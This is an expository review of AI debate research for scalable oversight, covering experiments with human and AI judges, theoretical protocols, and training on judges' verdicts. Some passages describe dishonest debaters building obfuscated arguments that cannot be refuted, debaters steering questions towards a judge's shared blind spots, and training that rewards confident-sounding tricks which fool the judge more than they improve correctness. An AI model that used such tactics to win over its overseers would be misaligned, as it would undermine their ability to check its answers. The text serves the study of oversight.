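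Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech, its verdict matched the one it gave after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases on those three pairings. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. Later rounds could still matter in training, where debaters have thousands of attempts to learn how to use them.

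The study tested only five pairings, and the successful ones were also the most capable. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. With a simpler instruction to the judge, the improvement for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge's performance without the critic improved.

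### The last word

Two debaters can speak simultaneously or in sequence. In a simultaneous round, each writes without seeing the other's new speech. In a sequential round, the second speaker reads the first speaker's speech before writing. If Alice speaks first in three sequential rounds, Bob can answer all three of her speeches, but she can answer only his first two.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried both arrangements on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Four models debated each other in every pairing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pairing held 290 sequential debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of these, and chance would rarely move the figure outside 128 to 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker's wins were far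 above that range. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, which left less room for the order to matter.

Having the last word may not fully explain the second speaker's advantage. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own opinion. Models often changed sides to suit this imaginary judge. The real judge had no such personality and tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of who defended it. The second speaker may therefore often have been left with the side that the models, and perhaps the judge, had favoured from the start.

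Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns. This is consistent with Carro and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Suppose the true side would win 70% of debates if order had no effect, and speaking last adds ten percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The true side then wins 80% of debates when it speaks last and 60% when it speaks first. If the experimenter randomises the order, the average is still 70%. Order would then change individual verdicts without changing average accuracy, and a debater who always spoke last would win some debates only because of its position. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their later study with human judges to avoid favouring the second speaker.

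Nor does the advantage always go to the same speaker. In the detective debates, human judges seemed to favour whoever spoke first.

Researchers cancel such effects by swapping the debaters' sides or the order of their speeches. If the debaters exchange sides and argue again, the result shows whether one of them is better or merely had the easier answer. Having the judge read the same speeches in the opposite order cancels the effect of reading order, but only in simultaneous debates, because a sequential speech replies to the one before it. Organisers have to rerun a sequential debate with the other speaker opening. Swapping sides is harder still when one debater is a person, because they will remember the AI's best points from the first debate.

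One side can control how the judge sees the problem even when both sides get equal turns. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could divide a physics question in a misleading way and then make individually true claims. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking that framework, judges seemed to do worse than when the honest debater presented its own case. The team's later rules therefore had both sides build a case and attack the other's, at the same time.

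### Arguments too long to refute

Theoretical versions of debate usually give the two sides unequal jobs. In the prime-counting example, Alice splits her claim and Bob has to pick the false part. In Barnes and colleagues' format, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so the burden of proof was on Bob.

That is fair only if Bob can find the false claim. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) use the term "obfuscated arguments" for the very large arguments that had defeated their honest debaters. A few of the many steps in such an argument are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument like this.

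Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies it as composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. One of those claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times. Since they can't, they have to guess. If there is a single error, the chance of still following it after ten guesses between two halves is one in 1,024.

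Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. Their physics debates worried them more. In those debates, the dishonest debater looked for a supporting claim that sounded like something an honest person would say and had about an even chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong. The debater then supported that claim in the same way, and repeated this until the case rested on many plausible claims and no branch looked more suspicious than the others.

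Moving the burden of proof to Alice doesn't solve the problem. If she loses whenever Bob says that her long argument probably contains an error, a dishonest Bob can defeat an honest argument. The judge sees almost the same debate whether the argument is true or false, with one side confident, the other doubtful, and every checked step correct. Letting unrefuted arguments stand would protect long true arguments, but it would also let long false ones win.

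Arguments can easily become this long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short calculation that people can't judge, while the version they can judge is too long for the AI to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would find any flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail.

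### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and Christiano had already designed a rule against a different trick, changing what a word means. In a version of the ice puzzle with an iceberg, the dishonest debater says that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill because the escaping air no longer takes up room. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater can answer each objection with whichever meaning suits it.

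Their answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. The honest debater may put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy saved when the opponent made the statement. If asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy has to choose without knowing which meaning the opponent will need later in the debate. If it says no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge both.

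In theory, this extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, each of whom knows what the other would answer. It also relies on instructing the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so one proven lie decides the debate and any claim both debaters accept counts as true. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false in practice, but argue that it does no harm if honest play beats every dishonest strategy, because the best strategy is then to be honest. They do worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model little reason to become slightly less dishonest during training.

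Cross-examination doesn't solve obfuscated arguments. A debater who doesn't know where the error is can answer every question consistently, and so can its copies.

The rule also can't apply equally to a person and an AI, because a person has no copies. Barnes and colleagues suggested a substitute for human teams of two, but had not tested it. One partner leaves the room while the other debates, and later answers the question having read only the early part of the debate. The opposing team wins if its own absent partner can tell the two answers apart.

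### Making the proposer's argument robust

Later theorists changed what Alice has to prove. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, Alice is the prover and splits a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The method works for questions that debaters can break down so that small errors in the parts don't change the overall conclusion.

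In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in the guarantees of prover-estimator debate. It guarantees correct verdicts only on average over many questions, so it could still fail on a particular one. An honest estimator can beat any dishonest prover, but the winning strategy may depend on what that prover does, which makes it harder to learn in training. Their own protocol, published in October 2026, covers the same questions without these weaknesses.

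Suppose an AI called Alice has written a social science paper, and everyone agrees to accept one of its assumptions if most of the 99 studies on the subject support it. Alice says that 66 do. If a majority don't, then at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one-in-four chance of finding a misreported one. The debate then continues about the study he picked.

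If Alice says that 50 of the 99 studies support her, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him point this out, and Alice then loses immediately, even if she is telling the truth.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. The value of ρ is just under 4 when Alice claims 66 studies and rises to 50 when she claims only 50 studies. If ρ is at most 4 at every step, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of continuing to follow a lie at each step. After d steps the chance is at least 1/ρᵈ, so after three steps it is at least 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would then catch a dishonest Alice 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³, or 970,299, claims.

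The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If Alice is honest, she always wins, provided that she can answer the smaller questions and the problem has a robust breakdown. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions.

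As a result, many sound arguments become inadmissible. When every step of an argument has to hold, ρ equals the number of steps, so a valid deduction with a thousand steps fails as badly as a false one. The burden of proof is on Alice again, but she has to show that her argument would still hold if it contained some mistakes.

The protocol also needs a very consistent judge. The proofs treat human judgement as a fixed source of answers, and a verdict is correct only in the sense that it agrees with them. An honest Alice has to win all 190 repetitions, so if the judge slips at random on 1% of final questions, her chance of doing so is about 15%. Asking each final question several times would remove random slips, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

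### Resolving disagreements without an opponent

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models cooperate instead. Two different models answered difficult multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers kept 620 cases where only one was right. In each turn, both models identified the point their disagreement depended on, then either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a much weaker model read it and gave a verdict. In the comparison debates, neither model could change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

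| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who never reply to each other | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better of the two models, without a judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random when the judges were very weak (one was Gemma 3 4B). With stronger judges, it did slightly better than cooperation.

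The bottom row is a reason for caution about the main result. In each pair, the same model was better on all three sets of questions, so a supervisor who trusted that model would have done better on average than one who used disagreement resolution. The cooperative method beat the better model only with GLM and Kimi.

The judges also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Almost every wrong verdict therefore came after the two models had agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, Claude alone was right 64% of the time, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time after Claude had talked with GPT-4o. They were right about 57% of the time with two consultants who never replied to each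 other.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would undermine debate as much as it would the cooperative method. This is doubtful because debate gives the other side a reason to expose a dishonest model, while the cooperative method gives it a reason to reach agreement. The experiment also left out questions on which both models began with the same wrong answer. The models have no disagreement to resolve on those questions, so only a critic assigned to look for errors would warn the judge.

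## What judges bring to a debate and what they take away

Judges usually come to a debate with an opinion about the question or the debaters, and the debate can change it. A human judge can learn whether a claim is true, how far to trust a debater or others of the same kind, and which habits of judging tend to produce correct verdicts. If the rules are unequal and the judge doesn't know it, all three lessons can be wrong.

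Suppose a person and an AI debate factual questions every week before the same judge. The organisers let only the person cite sources and don't tell the judge. As in the earlier quotation example, a debater finds a source 80% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong.

The judge takes the AI's lack of sources as a sign that its answer is false, so she votes for the person too often and is right 62.5% of the time instead of 75%.

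The judge also draws a conclusion about AIs in general. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that AIs cite a source in 80% of their debates or in only 20%. A debate in which the AI cites nothing is four times as likely if the lower figure is right, so after three such debates she puts the odds at 64 to 1 that AIs seldom cite sources. She should have learned nothing about how often AIs cite, because the rules banned the AI from citing and it would have cited nothing in either case. She may carry her distrust into other debates where the AI is free to cite.

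If the organisers tell her the right answer after each verdict, she will stop counting the AI's lack of sources against it. She will learn to back the person when the person has a source and the AI otherwise, which makes her right 75% of the time. But that habit depends on a rule she still doesn't know about, that only the person may cite sources. If the organisers later reverse the rule so that only the AI may cite, the person never has a source, so she backs the AI every time and is right only half the time.

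### The experiment with 507 judges

Carro and colleagues tested how well a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 corrects what people already believe. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. The questions covered ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers.

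Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with the false belief. Participants then answered a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, they were asked whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market, or only funded research that it later judged not viable. They then read a debate on the narrower question and answered it again.

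Only 92 of the 507 people were in the main debate condition, where accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53). Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Accuracy began below 50% because a false general belief leads people towards the false specific answer.

The final figure is still close to the 50% that guessing would give, which falls within the margin of error for 92 judges (about 47% to 68%). Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who began with the true belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with the false one. The debate helped the misinformed group a great deal, but they still did worse than chance.

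Two more groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. They had done the same task up to that point, so their results from before the discussion are a useful check on the main result.

| What the group did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate (before a discussion with other people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
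| Read a debate (before a discussion with two AIs) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a single adviser (consultancy) | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain of 16.3 points is the largest of the three, partly because that group happened to start lowest. It is also the only one that remains statistically significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. Across the three debate groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, with a margin of error of about five points on the final figure. Debate therefore probably leaves people better than chance, though by less than ten points. The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates reached 84%, but their debaters could show them verified quotes, while these judges had to rely on what the debaters told them.

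Consultancy, in which an adviser has no opponent, did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their confidence the most, from 57.4 to 73.4. Debate raised their confidence from 58.2 to 67.9.

Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Of the pooled judgements from people who had read a debate, 61.3% were correct. This rose to 74.0% among judgements with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% with a cut-off of 85, though only 27.6% of judgements met the higher cut-off. Someone using verdicts to train or evaluate a model could discard the low-confidence ones, but with a cut-off of 85 they would need to collect about four judgements for each one they kept. A cut-off that works for debates can't be applied to consultancies, where the average judge reported a confidence of 73 and was right about half the time. People with little confidence before the debate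 seemed to gain about four points more than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether a debate teaches people about the wider subject. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Before the debate, 50.6% answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, since 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main condition. However, that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and 58.4% isn't reliably different from guessing. The two questions may also differ in difficulty.

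Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without experts to verify them. Each question was also a simple choice between two facts, so the results may not extend to long or technical problems.

### Judges with strong opinions

Many people have strong views about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 who accepted mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o used reference sources to argue for and against each claim, and the judges could question them over three rounds. In the consultancies, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

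Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. The paper's summary gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The summary's figures differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

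In consultancy, where nobody argues the other side, a judge's starting answer matters. When the adviser argued against a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one in 75% of cases. When the adviser argued against a right answer, the judge still gave it up in 51% of cases. So judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but it often failed them. Mainstream judges moved from right to wrong in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates.

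Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy, though still not well. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate, and worse after a consultancy.

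The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

### Trust in the AI

Judges also bring an opinion of the AI. When two copies of a model debate assigned sides, that opinion gives the judge no reason to favour either side. But if a model proposes its own solution and a critic attacks it, the judge knows which answer the model chose and may lean towards that answer before reading the criticism.

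Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this kind of leaning without a full debate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions with two possible answers each, on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability, saw an answer from GPT-4, were told that such answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Half also received questions GPT-4 suggested looking into.

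GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for participants with the suggested questions and 74% for those without them. On average, then, 20 minutes of research on each question made participants no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

After the research, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose, even on the questions it had got wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and concluded that it must be right. That reasoning is partly sound. If a layperson's search exposes a wrong answer three times in ten, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to about 81%. But when the search does expose a wrong answer, confidence should fall to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The rise on wrong answers suggests that people either found very little or explained away what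 they found. Confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value.

Poor guidance was probably part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people were most often right when they didn't talk to the assistant, and accuracy was lower with each additional turn of conversation, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's.

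A person can be right more often than the AI without any skill at judging. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she guesses at the questions she doesn't know, she is right 65% of the time. If she instead accepts the AI's answers to them, she is right 82.5% of the time. But she has caught none of the AI's mistakes on those questions, and they are the ones for which people want scalable oversight.

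They also ran an earlier experiment that was closer to a debate. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a short argument for each possible answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, people who only talked with it 69%, and those who also read the paired arguments 73%. The arguments didn't reply to each other, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about longer debates. They recommend that such studies also compare a method with open consultancy, because a judge can do well in open consultancy by deferring to the adviser. They knew of no published test in which human judges advised by a leading model had beaten that baseline.

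A judge's opinion of AI debaters can be accurate and still go out of date. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 study, judges rated GPT-4 below the human debaters for its evidence (2.2 against 2.5 out of 5) and for how well it answered its opponent (1.6 against 2.5). Both followed the same quotation rules and GPT-4 quoted much less, so the judges had learned something true about it. But a judge who still expected weak evidence from an AI would underrate a current model.

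### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges and collected more than 75,000 decisions. They tested each model with no assigned belief, and also after instructing it to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the models read a debate.

| Judge | No belief given: before | After | Belief given: before | After |
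|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain without a belief, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with a belief. Among small open models without a belief, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

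The comparison with people is less direct than it looks. Without an assigned belief, these models already knew most of the answers, so the debate could teach them little and could easily mislead them. With an assigned belief, they were playing a role, with instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that refused to change its mind may have been following the first of these instructions. Before the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief was right only 3.5% of the time, while people with a real false belief in the main debate condition were right 20% of the time.

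In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged more accurately when it was given a persona. GPT-4o judges assigned the age, politics and pandemic beliefs of the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate if the debaters also knew the judge's profile, and 77.3% if they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

People and AI judges can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The participants and the plain GPT-4o judge were each right about 70% of the time, but they gave the same verdict on only 68% of the debates. They would have agreed on 58% if their errors had been unrelated, so their mistakes overlapped, but only partly.

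Judging a speech is a different skill from finding the right answer. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in 23 AI models, using 631 opening speeches from the Project Debater research. Fifteen people had scored each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening for its side, and the models scored the same speeches. Some models agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, and larger models mostly ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did.

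The AI judges gave lower scores than people did, mostly to speeches written by machines. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average. The best AI judges scored speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts, so they don't seem to be biased against machine writing in general. They may just score weak speeches lower than people do.

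An organiser who replaces human judges with AI judges might keep roughly the same ranking but get very different scores. If people score one side and an AI scores the other, the difference between the judges will look like a difference between the debaters.

### Juries and votes

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right 75% of the time.

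By the same arithmetic, when judges are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time. In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed juries as a partial remedy for judge hacking and gave this loss of accuracy as their main limit. Debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and if the whole jury shares a blind spot, voting can amplify the error.

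A hypothetical example shows why steering matters. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on 80% of questions, but a shared bias makes them right only 30% of the time on the other 20%. Overall, one judge is right 62% of the time and a majority vote of eleven judges is right 75% of the time, so juries would do well in an evaluation. Now suppose a debater learns to frame every question to trigger the shared bias. One judge is then right 30% of the time, and the jury about 8%.

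Carro and colleagues tested voting after the fact by grouping participants who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, the highest for people in the study. That is a difference of two juries, so it is weak evidence that weighting helps. The simple majority's 62.5% is close to the 63% expected from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time.

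In the juries, voting also did not cancel out a belief that most members shared. The weighted vote after the debate was right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 44.4% of the time when most had started with the false one.

Discussion had no measurable effect. People who talked to each other for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Those who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

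AI juries have a worse problem, because copies of one model make nearly the same mistakes. Researchers measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when judges err independently and 1 when they always err together. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the share of wrong votes among K judges, each with error rate ε, as proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

K judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ provide only as much information as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated ρ between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of copies of the model Qwen3 on one benchmark. At 0.95, three copies are equivalent to 1.03 independent judges and a thousand copies to 1.05. Mixing models from different developers didn't make the judges independent in that study. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time,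 0.06 percentage points more often than its best member alone.

People and AI judges overlap less in their errors. The agreement rate in the COVID-19 study implies a correlation of about 0.24 between the participants' errors and those of the plain GPT-4o judge. A vote that mixed people with AI judges might therefore improve accuracy more than a vote among copies of the same model, though Carro and colleagues tested only discussion between them.

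Discussion can make AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed models and personas reversed the pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed panel of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which helped. Expanding from three judges to seven did not reliably change the final accuracy of any method they tried.

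### Feedback and practice

Judges differ a lot in skill. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges judged 36 debates between people and were right in all of them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. If people can learn what those judges do, training might improve verdicts more than adding jurors would.

Accuracy is a crude guide for such training because it mixes two things: how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, and how ready she is to believe claims of any kind. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal without an experiment, recommends a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime) that separates them. It is

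d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims the judge accepts, F is the share of false claims she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A trusting judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. A suspicious judge who accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones has the same d′. They need different advice, since she should believe less and he should believe more, although neither is better at spotting a lie.

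The same proposal cites a 2020 experiment in which people predicted their own results and then saw them, which removed their underconfidence. It also cites a 2021 review that found such training improves how well people monitor their own judgement, with an average effect of about 0.56 standard deviations. Neither concerned debates, and judges can't get this kind of feedback on the questions that matter most for oversight, because nobody knows the answers. They would have to practise on questions with known answers and then apply the skill to questions without them. They would also carry over any habits that had helped only because of the rules they practised under.

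*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several open questions, including whether giving raters more time helps, whether weighting their answers by confidence improves training, and whether they can learn to recognise an untrustworthy AI from its tone, as people sometimes can with human experts.

There is little evidence on what judges learn over time. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate so that one debate wouldn't influence the next. In the COVID-19 study, people judged almost nine debates each on average, but the statistical models don't account for how many a person had already judged, so they can't show whether judges improved with practice. Both studies, and Recchia and colleagues' experiment, asked for the final answer right after the debate or the research, so none of them can show whether a correction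 lasts. If a judge comes to distrust a debater who broke no rule, that distrust could fade, or it could persist after she has forgotten the debate.

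## Training on verdicts

A judge who draws the wrong lesson from an unequal debate may eventually forget it. But when developers train a model on verdicts, the lesson becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and further training on the same kind of verdict strengthens it. Unequal rules can affect the model through the reward for each debate, or through a second AI model that learns to imitate past verdicts and then takes over the judging.

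### The loop and its reward

In the mathematics game that Brown-Cohen and Kenton used at Google DeepMind, a judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique and votes several times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for Alice gives her 0.75 and him 0.25. The training algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so the updates train it in both roles.

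The algorithm learns only from the reward. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and Alice is right 60% of the time. Her average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. A better method that makes her right 85% of the time would raise it to 0.74. So would a confident closing sentence that makes the judge ten percentage points more likely to accept any solution, right or wrong.

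If Alice uses a change with probability q, the simplest algorithm of this kind (policy gradient) raises the log-odds of her using it in proportion to

q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ is her average reward with the change and R₀ without it. If she tries each change a tenth of the time, the push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 for both. The training reinforces the closing sentence as strongly as a 25-point improvement in her mathematics.

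Training on verdicts can even reinforce a change that makes her less accurate. Suppose she skips the hard steps, which cuts her accuracy to 50% but makes every solution read more smoothly and adds the same ten points. Her reward is then 0.70, still above 0.64.

Tricks that raise every solution's chance of acceptance equally do little harm at first, because better mathematics still increases Alice's reward. But acceptance can't go above 100%. After five such tricks, the judge accepts every right solution and 90% of wrong ones. Alice's reward is then nearly perfect, and the better method adds only 0.025 to it instead of 0.10.

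When the Google DeepMind team trained on a fifth of its questions, learning to convince the judge also generalised to new questions better than learning correct mathematics. The team thinks this is because a judge's weaknesses are probably similar on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some of them.

An opponent can cancel a trick by using it too. If Bob writes just as confidently, he takes back the ten points. The judge again accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and only the better method still gives an advantage. Bob can't do this when the format allows only one side to use the trick. In the detective debates, one-sided tricks moved verdicts by about nine points, close to the ten assumed here.

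### Debaters trained under equal rules

The first training success came from a debate format with the same rules for both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. One copy of the model defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, in two speeches each. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, played the debate to its end from each, and rewarded each speech by how confident the judge ended up in the speaker's side.

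The starting model won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, and the final model won 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain but far more than chance would produce. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants for comparison. The consultants became more convincing too, but judges became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model, while consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though the consultants' figure is barely distinguishable from chance. Of what the consultants quoted in their second speech, 98% repeated the first. A different judge, not used in training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

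Arnesen and colleagues point out that rewarding a tactic that works equally well for true and false claims should not improve a judge's accuracy. The four-point gain therefore suggests that the debaters learned something more useful, probably to show more evidence. However, the gain came from a setting where evidence is easy to show, and the researchers found little sign that rebuttals influenced the judge.

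### Google DeepMind's experiment

The August 2026 study by Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues moved to tasks with no hidden text, in which the model had to produce its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge answered the unseen questions itself, it got 66.7% right. Alice started slightly below that score and soon passed it. The setup resembles a company using last year's model to supervise this year's, although both models are now well behind the best.

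The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the average vote was the reward. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for matching them.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| A program checks her answer | 77.3% |

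Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The last row also comes from a single run.

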